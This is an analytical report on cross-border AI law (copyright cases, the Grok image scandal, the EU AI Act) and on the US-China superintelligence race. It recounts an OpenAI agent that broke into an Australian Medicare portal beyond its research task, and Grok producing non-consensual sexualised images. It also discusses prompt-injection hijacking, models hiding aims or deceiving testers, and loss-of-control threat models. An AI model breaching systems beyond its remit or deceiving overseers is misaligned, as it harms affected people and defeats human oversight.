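Export controls help the US government pressure foreign developers, but they do nothing for people already harmed by a foreign AI system. The foreign customers who lost Fable 5 in June had little prospect of a legal remedy, and the same is true of people living near the Gulf data centres that Iran threatened.

Three recent disputes involve more direct harms. A developer trained a model on other people's photographs, an AI agent broke into a government website, and a chatbot produced sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Governments could do least about training that happened abroad, and most about a service that reached users in their own country.

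### Why Getty dropped its claim about training

Getty Images licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other customers. In January 2023 it sued Stability AI, an English company, over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs from its websites to train the model. Stability accepted that the training had used at least some of them.

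People in several countries had helped make the model. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), researchers at German universities developed the underlying design, and a non-profit in Hamburg assembled the list of image links and captions. Stability gave two of the researchers remote access to an Amazon computing cluster outside the United Kingdom. Stability says training copied the images to the cluster's storage and then into its chips' memory.

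The English court had full authority over Stability, but British copyright law covers only copying that happens in the United Kingdom. In 2023 the judge, Joanna Smith, refused Stability's request to dismiss the training claim before trial. Getty dropped the claim by the end of the trial in June 2025, accepting that it had no evidence of any training in Britain. So Smith never decided where the training took place, or whether it would have been lawful in Britain.

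A developer can arrange this defence fairly easily by renting chips in another country. The copyright owner may still be able to sue where the copying happened. Getty has also sued Stability in the United States, but there a developer can argue that training is fair use, a defence with no equivalent in British law.

Getty's English case did lead Stability to block the Stable Diffusion prompts that produced pictures closely resembling Getty's photographs, and Getty then dropped its claim over those pictures too. Getty also sued under trade mark law over some pictures that carried imitations of its watermark. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, most of the trade mark claim failed, but the court could decide it because people in Britain could produce such pictures.

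### The court's ruling on the imported model

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule about imports. Suppose a printer abroad makes unlicensed copies of a novel and a dealer knowingly brings them to London to sell. British law doesn't cover the printing, but the dealer still infringes copyright, because making those copies in Britain would have been illegal. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was also an "infringing copy", because training it in Britain would have infringed Getty's rights.

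The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) calls this a novel attempt to get around the territorial limits of copyright. If it had worked, every generative model trained on unlicensed work could have become an infringing copy once somebody downloaded it in the UK.

In November 2025 the court accepted part of the argument, deciding that an imported "article" can be intangible, so model weights could count as one, according to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025). But Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored the photographs, only patterns learned from them. The law firm Sidley (2025) explains that, on this reasoning, something isn't an infringing copy just because infringing copies were used to make it.

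Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge who granted it said the issue had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reported. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The outcome depends on whether an infringing copy must contain an actual copy of the work.

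Even a complete victory for Getty would leave a large gap. Downloading a model in Britain may count as importing it, but using one on a foreign server does not. A developer could therefore keep its weights abroad and still serve British customers over the internet.

### A German ruling on training in the United States

A court in Munich went much further on 31 July 2026. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and music publishers, had sued Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno accepted that it had taken them from YouTube for its training data, but argued that American fair use law covered the training and that a German court couldn't rule on it.

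The German court ruled on the copying in America even though, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains, it would normally hear only claims about infringement in Germany when the defendant is a foreign company. A special law lets collecting societies bring all their claims against the same infringer in one court. The judges applied American copyright law to the copying in America, devoting 31 of the judgment's 137 pages to it, and rejected the fair use defence.

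The judges also found that Suno's models had memorised the songs, since short, simple prompts produced recognisable versions of them. Copies of those models were on servers in Germany, so the judges could apply German law to that storage. The two results differ partly because Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs.

The court ordered Suno to stop using the songs for training, even within the United States. It also ruled that GEMA was entitled to damages but didn't set an amount. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes the decision as the first in Europe to impose copyright liability for training done entirely outside the EU.

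The ruling isn't final, and it would help few other people, because a photographer, a novelist or a company like Getty can't use the special law for collecting societies. GEMA may also struggle to enforce the order. German judges can punish Suno through its business in Germany, but GEMA would probably need an American court's help to stop training in America, and that court might well disagree with the German judges about fair use.

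Under the EU's AI Act, any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who have opted out of having their work used for training. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that developers can't gain an advantage by training under weaker rules.

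EU copyright law generally doesn't cover copying in Virginia, so a developer could argue that its policy complies with EU law even if it ignored opt-outs there. The Act's preamble suggests otherwise, but a preamble only helps judges interpret the binding articles. The duty also doesn't give a photographer a right to payment. In the Suno case, the Munich court held that a developer can meet its duties under the Act and still infringe copyright.

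Claims about a model's answers avoid most of this difficulty, because the user receives the answers in Europe. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model's responses infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court doesn't have to follow that advice.

### The OpenAI agent that broke into a Medicare portal

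On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

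In a later email to the government, OpenAI wrote that the model had run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records, other personal information or passwords, or that it kept access to the system.

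| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |

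OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs, which may explain why it took until August, but not why the company then waited 29 days to tell Services Australia. It sent the email to an inbox where members of the public report security problems, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency was also slow to tell the rest of the government, including Australia's AI Safety Institute.

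Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese called the direct effects minor but said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) also reports this criticism.

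The complaint about the delay is justified even if no patient was harmed. For 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, it knew about a weakness in a foreign government's website that the government did not know about. Even if OpenAI's agent never came back, a criminal could have found the same weakness.

### What Australian law could do about it

Australian criminal law covers unauthorised access to restricted data, and it can apply when someone abroad breaks into a computer in Australia. Intent would be hard to prove, because OpenAI's staff asked for research on medical spending and nobody is known to have told the agent to break in. An AI agent can't be prosecuted, so prosecutors would have to show that the company itself was at fault, for instance because its managers tolerated this kind of risk.

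Australia's rules on reporting breaches probably didn't help either. They mostly require the organisation that holds the personal data or runs the essential system to report, which in this case was Services Australia, and it didn't know about the breach. The main privacy rule also applies only when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm, and OpenAI said the agent had seen no personal information.

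OpenAI might therefore not have broken any Australian reporting rule by waiting 83 days. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A useful law would require a developer to tell the affected organisation and a named government office within a few days of discovering such a breach. Australia could enforce that duty against OpenAI because the company does business there.

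More data centres in Australia would not have solved the problem, because an agent on a server in Texas can reach a public website in Canberra as easily as an agent on a server in Sydney can. A local data centre would make it easier for Australian investigators to seize records, but only after somebody had told them to look.

### The Grok image scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or see-through clothes. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. Some of the photographs showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

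The person in the photograph, the user who asked for the edit and the computer that produced it could each be in a different country. Nobody had a duty to tell the person pictured about the edit, and many victims found out only because they or someone they knew saw it on X.

Governments could apply their own laws to xAI, the American company that made Grok and owned X, because it offered the service to people in their countries. The governments didn't need to establish where the computing had happened.

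| Authority | What it did in January 2026 | What it could impose |
|---|---|---|
| **Indonesia** | Blocked Grok on 10 January | A continued block |
| **Malaysia** | Blocked Grok on 11 January | A continued block and legal action |
| **United Kingdom** | The media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
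| **European Commission** | Told X to keep its records on Grok, then opened a formal case on 26 January | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| **California** | Its attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered xAI to stop two days later | A lawsuit and penalties |

X first limited image generation on the network to paying customers. That meant fewer people could abuse the tool, but those who still did were paying for it. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, for all users. It also said it would block people from generating such images in countries where doing so is illegal.

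A block of this kind depends on where the user is, not where the victim is. If Malaysia bans such images and another country allows them, a user there could still make one of a Malaysian woman and send it to her employer. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even after they told it that those people hadn't consented.

Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X made changes, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February. It is hard to say how much the two blocks contributed to those changes, since Britain, the EU and California were pressing the company in the same weeks. Removing a feature also costs a company little compared with paying thousands of copyright owners.

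The formal cases move much more slowly. By the end of February 2026, data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland had opened their own investigations and French prosecutors had searched X's offices in Paris, but neither Ofcom nor the Commission had fined the company over the images. In an earlier case against X, the Commission took two years to impose a first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025.

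British online safety law covers networks where people share content, so Ofcom could investigate X. But Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the law doesn't cover every kind of chatbot.

A fine goes to the government, so a victim who wants compensation usually has to sue. An American woman sued xAI in New York over pictures of her, and the company sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her case there. A victim in Jakarta would face the same argument if she had an account, and would also have to pay for a lawyer on another continent.

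### How the EU AI Act applies to foreign companies

The AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply to a foreign company that never sells directly to Europe, if people in the EU use its system's output. If the Malaysian firm in the earlier example served a hospital in Lisbon instead of one in Brazil, the Act could cover it.

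The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

| Type of model | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| **Any general-purpose model** | Keep technical records, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data |
| **Open-weight model without systemic risk** | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
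| **Model with systemic risk** | Meet all the duties in the first row, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents |

"Systemic risk" means that a model is capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. All the leading American models and the best Chinese ones are probably well above that figure.

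A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, so that regulators have someone to contact. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

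These powers depend on the company wanting to sell in Europe. OpenAI or Google would lose a lot by leaving, but a small developer outside Europe that earns no income there could ignore a fine.

The Act might not have covered a breach like the one in Australia. Its rules on general-purpose models apply once a company puts a model on the market, and the Medicare agent was internal. The "serious incidents" that developers must report are things like deaths or severe disruption to essential services, so someone reading program files on a statistics website may not qualify.

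The Act also gives an injured person little direct help. People can complain to a regulator and sometimes demand an explanation of a decision, but the Act doesn't entitle them to compensation. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

A revised EU directive on defective products fills part of that gap. EU countries must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective product kills or injures someone and its manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim or their family can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's representative in Europe. The Lisbon patient's family might then be able to sue in Portugal rather than in Malaysia. But the directive doesn't cover insults to dignity, so a victim of Grok could use it only if the images had caused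 a medically recognised psychological injury.

### Countries with less market power

Suppose a safety change would cost a developer $10 million a year, and the developer makes $4 million a year in a small country that demands it. The developer would rather leave. A country where it makes $200 million a year could insist on the same change. If three small countries like the first had the same rule, and one change satisfied all of them, the developer would make $12 million a year there, just enough to justify the change. This is why small countries gain by copying one another's rules.

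Nigeria has had some success on its own. Its consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its handling of users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine the following year. Meta said in court papers that Nigeria's demands might force it to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. A country of two million people would have had far more reason to fear that threat than Nigeria, which has more than 200 million.

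Any government that controls its internet providers can block a service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did. But people can get around a block, and those who relied on the service for honest work lose it. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms that had failed to register with the government. The block helped set off protests that were also fueled by anger about corruption. Dozens of people died, and the prime minister resigned within days.

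Poor countries can also benefit from rules made elsewhere. If the EU makes a developer test a model and repair a dangerous weakness, a user in Ghana gets the repaired model too. But a developer can limit other protections to Europe, as X did when it blocked images only where they were illegal. Ghana's government also doesn't automatically receive the reports that developers file with the European Commission.

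Victims can sue in the developer's home country, but American judges may dismiss a foreigner's case if they think another country's courts are better placed to hear it. They dismissed claims against the American company Union Carbide after gas from its Indian subsidiary's plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. The litigation continued in India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989.

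Courts at home are sometimes more willing to hear such cases. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court decided that it could hear a case against Meta over violence in Ethiopia. One of the claimants says that Facebook's algorithms spread posts that led to his father's murder. The decision did not settle whether Meta was responsible.

If such claimants win damages, they may have a better chance of collecting them than their government would have of collecting a fine. American courts often enforce foreign awards of damages to private people but generally refuse to enforce foreign fines. A small country's regulator may therefore never collect a fine from a developer with no property there, while a citizen with a court judgment could still pursue the company's assets in California.

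## Whether it matters if the United States or China builds superintelligence first

People harmed by today's AI systems can at least try to sue. That might be impossible once superintelligence exists, because the people who controlled it, or the system itself if nobody did, could be too powerful for any court or army to stop. Some people therefore think a democracy has to build it first. Others think the danger is much the same whether the United States or China builds it, and that racing makes the danger worse.

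### The case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", according to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against a race. Amodei thinks this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance that the United States and its allies had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He would benefit if governments agreed with him, but whether his argument is right doesn't depend on his motives.

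One argument that it matters which country builds superintelligence first is that AI could help a dictatorship stay in power. A dictator needs soldiers to fire on crowds, police to make arrests and officials to collect taxes, and any of them may refuse. Advanced AI could do most of this work without refusing. A ruling party that already controls the courts, the press and the army, as China's does, might then never lose power. An American president who tried the same thing would first have to get past judges, Congress, state governments, newspapers and the next election.

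Free institutions also expose mistakes. In the online forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant argues that the world would be less likely to hear about near misses and reckless decisions in a Chinese project, citing China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. Another says that American voters would have several chances to change direction during the early years of very advanced AI, while Chinese citizens might have none.

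Events in the United States in 2026 give this some support. Bloomberg published the letter behind the June order to Anthropic, members of Congress from both parties asked for the evidence, and a judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of the company. But the other designation still stands, the June order ended before any court ruled on it, and the government's framework for reviewing new models remains secret. These checks took weeks or months, and there might not be that much time to respond to a superintelligence.

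They also mainly protect Americans. The Canadians who lost Fable 5 in June could not vote in the United States, and neither can residents of Lagos or Jakarta. People there might still prefer an American lead, since foreigners can more easily influence a country with a free press and open courts, but they would depend on the goodwill of American voters.

### If nobody can control a superintelligence

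Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, think it hardly matters which country builds superintelligence first. They titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a proposed treaty starts from the same position, that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

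Their reasoning is based on how developers make these systems. Developers adjust a model's weights until it does well on training tasks, rather than writing aims into it, and they can't yet reliably tell from the weights what the model is aiming for. A model might behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave very differently once it has more power. Katzke and Futerman add that even a harmless-looking aim could lead a capable system to seek power, because power helps with almost any aim. If the system were stronger than every army, nobody could correct the mistake.

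American and Chinese developers train their models in much the same way, so they face the same problem of controlling a superintelligence. The American constitution restrains officials because other people can enforce it against them, but nobody could enforce it against a machine too powerful to overcome.

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. If it is nearly certain whoever builds a superintelligence, the country makes no difference. If avoiding it depends on how careful the developer is, the country matters to the extent that its government and companies make developers more careful. The technical argument therefore rules out national character as a protection, but not the possibility that one country's rules or habits would lower the risk.

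### If someone can control it

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American superintelligence could end American democracy even if it reliably obeyed its owners. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a security agency, would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A race would add to the danger because the project would have to be fast and secret, with little time for public oversight.

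This weakens the argument from free institutions. Those institutions work largely because a president needs other people's cooperation, and a superintelligence could remove that need in the United States as well as in China. A country with more independent institutions would still have more chances to stop a takeover before the system was finished.

Some critics of the race say the leader's character would matter more than the leader's nationality. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have little reason to fear dissent, and with enough wealth, even a mildly generous ruler could give most people good lives. They conclude that the aim should be to keep cruel people from controlling superintelligence, and that both countries have had better and worse leaders. In China, Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions. Under Deng Xiaoping, the same party began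 reforms that lifted hundreds of millions out of poverty, although Deng also approved the killing of protesters in 1989.

The comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. Mao's policies did so much damage partly because nobody could vote him out or safely contradict him. If leaders vary a lot, a country needs a way to remove the bad ones. American elections can do that as long as the president still has to win them to stay in power.

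As a participant in the online discussion points out, a realistic choice is more likely to be between a Chinese system that arrives three to six months after the American one and one that arrives six to twelve months after it. People rarely face a straight choice between the two countries. Export controls can lengthen the gap between the American and Chinese systems, but they don't determine what either country does with the time.

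### Would a fearful ruling party stop sooner?

The Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949 partly by preventing anyone else from becoming strong enough to challenge it. A superintelligence that ignored orders would be a far more dangerous rival than any general or billionaire. Some people therefore expect the party to stop a threatening project sooner than an American government would, even if its only motive was to protect itself.

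The party can act quickly against a large company. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the record share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. China has also sometimes put social stability ahead of the interests of AI companies. Its courts have ruled against employers who dismissed workers because AI could do their jobs, and the government has publicised those rulings. Neither example involved a dangerous model, so they show that the state can intervene, but not that it would recognise when it should.

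Leaders would need accurate reports to recognise that an AI system was dangerous, and officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated harvests, and the state then took grain that villages needed. In Wuhan, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. An engineer who found that a prestigious Chinese model was deceiving its testers could report this privately, but every manager further up would have a reason to play it down.

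American companies also delay disclosing bad news. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but Australian journalists could then obtain the government's emails and publish what had happened.

China may therefore be better able to stop a danger its leaders know about, while the United States may be better able to find one that somebody wants to hide. China's advantage in speed is uncertain, though, since the US government got Fable 5 taken offline three days after its release. Neither advantage would help much if a system hid its aims well enough to fool its own developers.

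### An illustration with invented numbers

The following made-up figures show how the two concerns trade off. Suppose a project's value is the chance that people keep control of the superintelligence, multiplied by the quality of the world its controllers then create. The best available outcome has a quality of 1, and losing control counts as zero.

| Project | Chance of keeping control | Quality of the result | Value |
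|---|---|---|---|
| **Unhurried American** | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| **Unhurried Chinese** | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| **Rushed American** | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| **Rushed Chinese** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The unhurried Chinese project comes out slightly ahead of the rushed American one, although its result is much worse if everything goes to plan. If both projects take equal care, the American one comes out far ahead. The answer depends on whether the difference in care is larger than the difference in the quality of the results. In this comparison, the rushed American project would need more than a 0.42 chance of going to plan to come out ahead.

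But the United States can't choose an unhurried Chinese project. It can choose only how fast to go itself, and slowing down might let a rushed Chinese project finish first. Suppose a rushed American project is certain to win, for a value of 0.40. If the United States slows down, it loses the race with probability *x*, so the expected value is:

0.70 × (1 − *x*) + 0.24 × *x* = 0.70 − 0.46*x*

This is better than 0.40 as long as *x* is below about 0.65. On these numbers, the United States should slow down unless that would give China roughly a two in three chance of winning.

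The result also depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be.

| Quality of a Chinese result | Slowing down is better if the chance of losing the race is below |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 52% |
| 0 | 43% |

If rushing is as dangerous as the illustration assumes, even someone who sees no value in a Chinese victory should accept a sizeable risk of one in order to slow down. This conclusion depends mostly on how dangerous rushing is. If rushing lowered the chance of keeping control only from 0.7 to 0.65 for either country, and the Chinese quality stayed at 0.6, slowing down would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing was below about 16%. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction would give the Chinese result a negative quality and want to hurry more.

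### Is the race a trap?

The case for racing depends on the assumptions that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished.

They see three ways the United States might avoid that, and find a problem with each:

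- **China hasn't realised what superintelligence means.** Then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- **The project stays secret.** This is unlikely, because a rival can watch construction, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- **China expects to win.** Then the race is so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

A country could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, because otherwise its rivals would catch up first. Such a jump would also leave developers the least time to adapt their safety methods, which would make loss of control more likely.

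Many people describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
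| **The United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. On average, holding back gives the United States 10*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, so the United States would need to be only about 11% confident that China will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspections could be enough.

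This answer depends on the payoffs, though. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the United States would need 50% confidence. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who believes that engineers can control a superintelligence, and that the winner will rule the world, may well see a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is persuasive mainly to governments that take loss of control seriously.

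Developers' own promises provide the most direct evidence that competition affects safety. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some made those pledges depend on what competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms others could check.

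American AI companies also compete with one another, so a larger lead over China would not by itself remove the pressure to move fast. A lead makes it possible to slow down safely, but someone still has to decide to do so. From tests in April 2026, the American government estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). No American developer is publicly known to have used that lead to pause.

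### Safety practice at American and Chinese companies

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Home state | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | United States | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | United States | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | United States (through Google) | C | 2.01 | D |
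| **Meta** | United States | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| **Z.ai** | China | D- | 0.88 | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | China | D- | 0.87 | F |
| **xAI** | United States | F | 0.65 | F |
| **DeepSeek** | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| **Mistral** | France | F | 0.33 | F |

The American companies average about 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI, two American companies, is about twice as large as the gap between those averages. American companies rank anywhere from first to seventh. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. Mistral's last place shows that strict European rules don't guarantee careful European developers.

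"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, so it is the category most relevant to superintelligence. No company scored above a D+. The leading American companies have better plans than their Chinese competitors, but the reviewers don't think any company's plan is adequate.

The grades partly measure openness. Companies gain credit for answering the institute's survey, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company that answered. They also gain credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a developer that disagrees with the statement loses marks. The reviewers attribute much of the Chinese companies' ratings to Chinese regulation. They also criticise leaving the danger of highly advanced AI to the government, which they call "complete passivity".

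Chinese developers publish very little about their safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of release. Researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested more models privately, but outsiders can't check unpublished tests. The count covers only Chinese models, so it doesn't show how much better American companies do.

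Outsiders know more about American developers than Chinese ones, but what they know is not very reassuring. In October 2026 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

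That is a poor basis for confidence about superintelligence, which by definition would not have limited abilities. It also concerns the company with the best grade in the index. The review supports one part of the case for the United States, because Anthropic showed METR evidence that it had withheld from the public, and METR could still publish its criticism. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have allowed a comparable review.

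### What US government tests of Chinese models found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US Commerce Department, which also runs export controls on chips. In 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

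Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise her email, and one message contains hidden instructions to send her passwords to a stranger. A secure agent ignores them. Resisting such attacks matters a great deal for anyone using DeepSeek, and a powerful AI that criminals could redirect would be very dangerous. But the test measures whether outsiders can hijack a model, not whether the model has aims of its own.

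CAISI also tests what models can do. In a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working cyberattacks. Kimi K3 beat Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. A test like this gives early warning about misuse and shows how far behind China is, but it doesn't show whether a model is safe.

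An American agency has an interest in finding faults in Chinese products. It can reduce suspicion of bias by setting its methods in advance, and CAISI says it committed to its main set of tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results. DeepSeek's own report made V4 look competitive with the best American models, but V4 did worse on some tests the company hadn't used. The 2025 figures are old, and DeepSeek may have since fixed some of the weaknesses.

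### Political censorship in models

In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did, Axios reports. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party positions in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Chinese speakers who live in China also have less access to other sources.

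Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers to politically sensitive questions. They found that the reasoning often contained sensitive material that the model left out of its answers or reworded. This suggests the model had learned the information and also learned to withhold it.

Such training might teach models to deceive, and a future system could use that skill against its developers. There is no good evidence yet that Chinese models are unusually skilled at deception. American developers also train models to withhold some of what they know, such as instructions for making drugs.

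China's censorship of chatbots is evidence of how the state might misuse superintelligence, but it is weak evidence about whether the state could control it. The Chinese state can already make companies build its political line into products that people use around the world, and a superintelligence under the party's control could probably promote that line far more effectively. But getting a chatbot to avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square is much easier than controlling a system that is cleverer than its makers.

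### Safety rules in both countries

China's national AI rules are older than those of the United States. Since August 2023, they have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register with the authorities. The assessments deal largely with a model's outputs, including political content. The rules don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

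No US federal law requires safety tests before release. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn about such risks.

Federal rules may follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, since it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

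Chinese developers face more government control than American developers before releasing an ordinary public chatbot. The Chinese government could use the same staff and procedures to control dangerous abilities, but it has mainly used them to control speech. Under American rules, the public learns more about what developers do.

Approval at release would come too late to prevent some of the dangers of superintelligence. A developer might use a new model inside the company for months, perhaps to build its successor, and a misaligned model could do harm during that time. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks they find in internal use. In either country, a rule aimed at superintelligence would have to apply before or during training.

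### Why an international halt depends on where compute is

MIRI's proposed treaty would apply at that stage. The group thinks it makes little difference which country builds a superintelligence, yet its plan depends heavily on knowing where the chips are. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would begin with the United States and China and later add other countries. It sets limits on the computation used to train a model:

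| Operations used in training | What the draft requires | Model in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | Nothing | |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | A report in advance, monitoring, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | Covenant-72B, about 4.8 × 10^23 |
| More than 10^24 | A ban | DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10^24 |

Volunteers trained Covenant-72B over the internet, using almost half the computation that the draft would allow anyone. Training today's frontier models takes hundreds of times more than the limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

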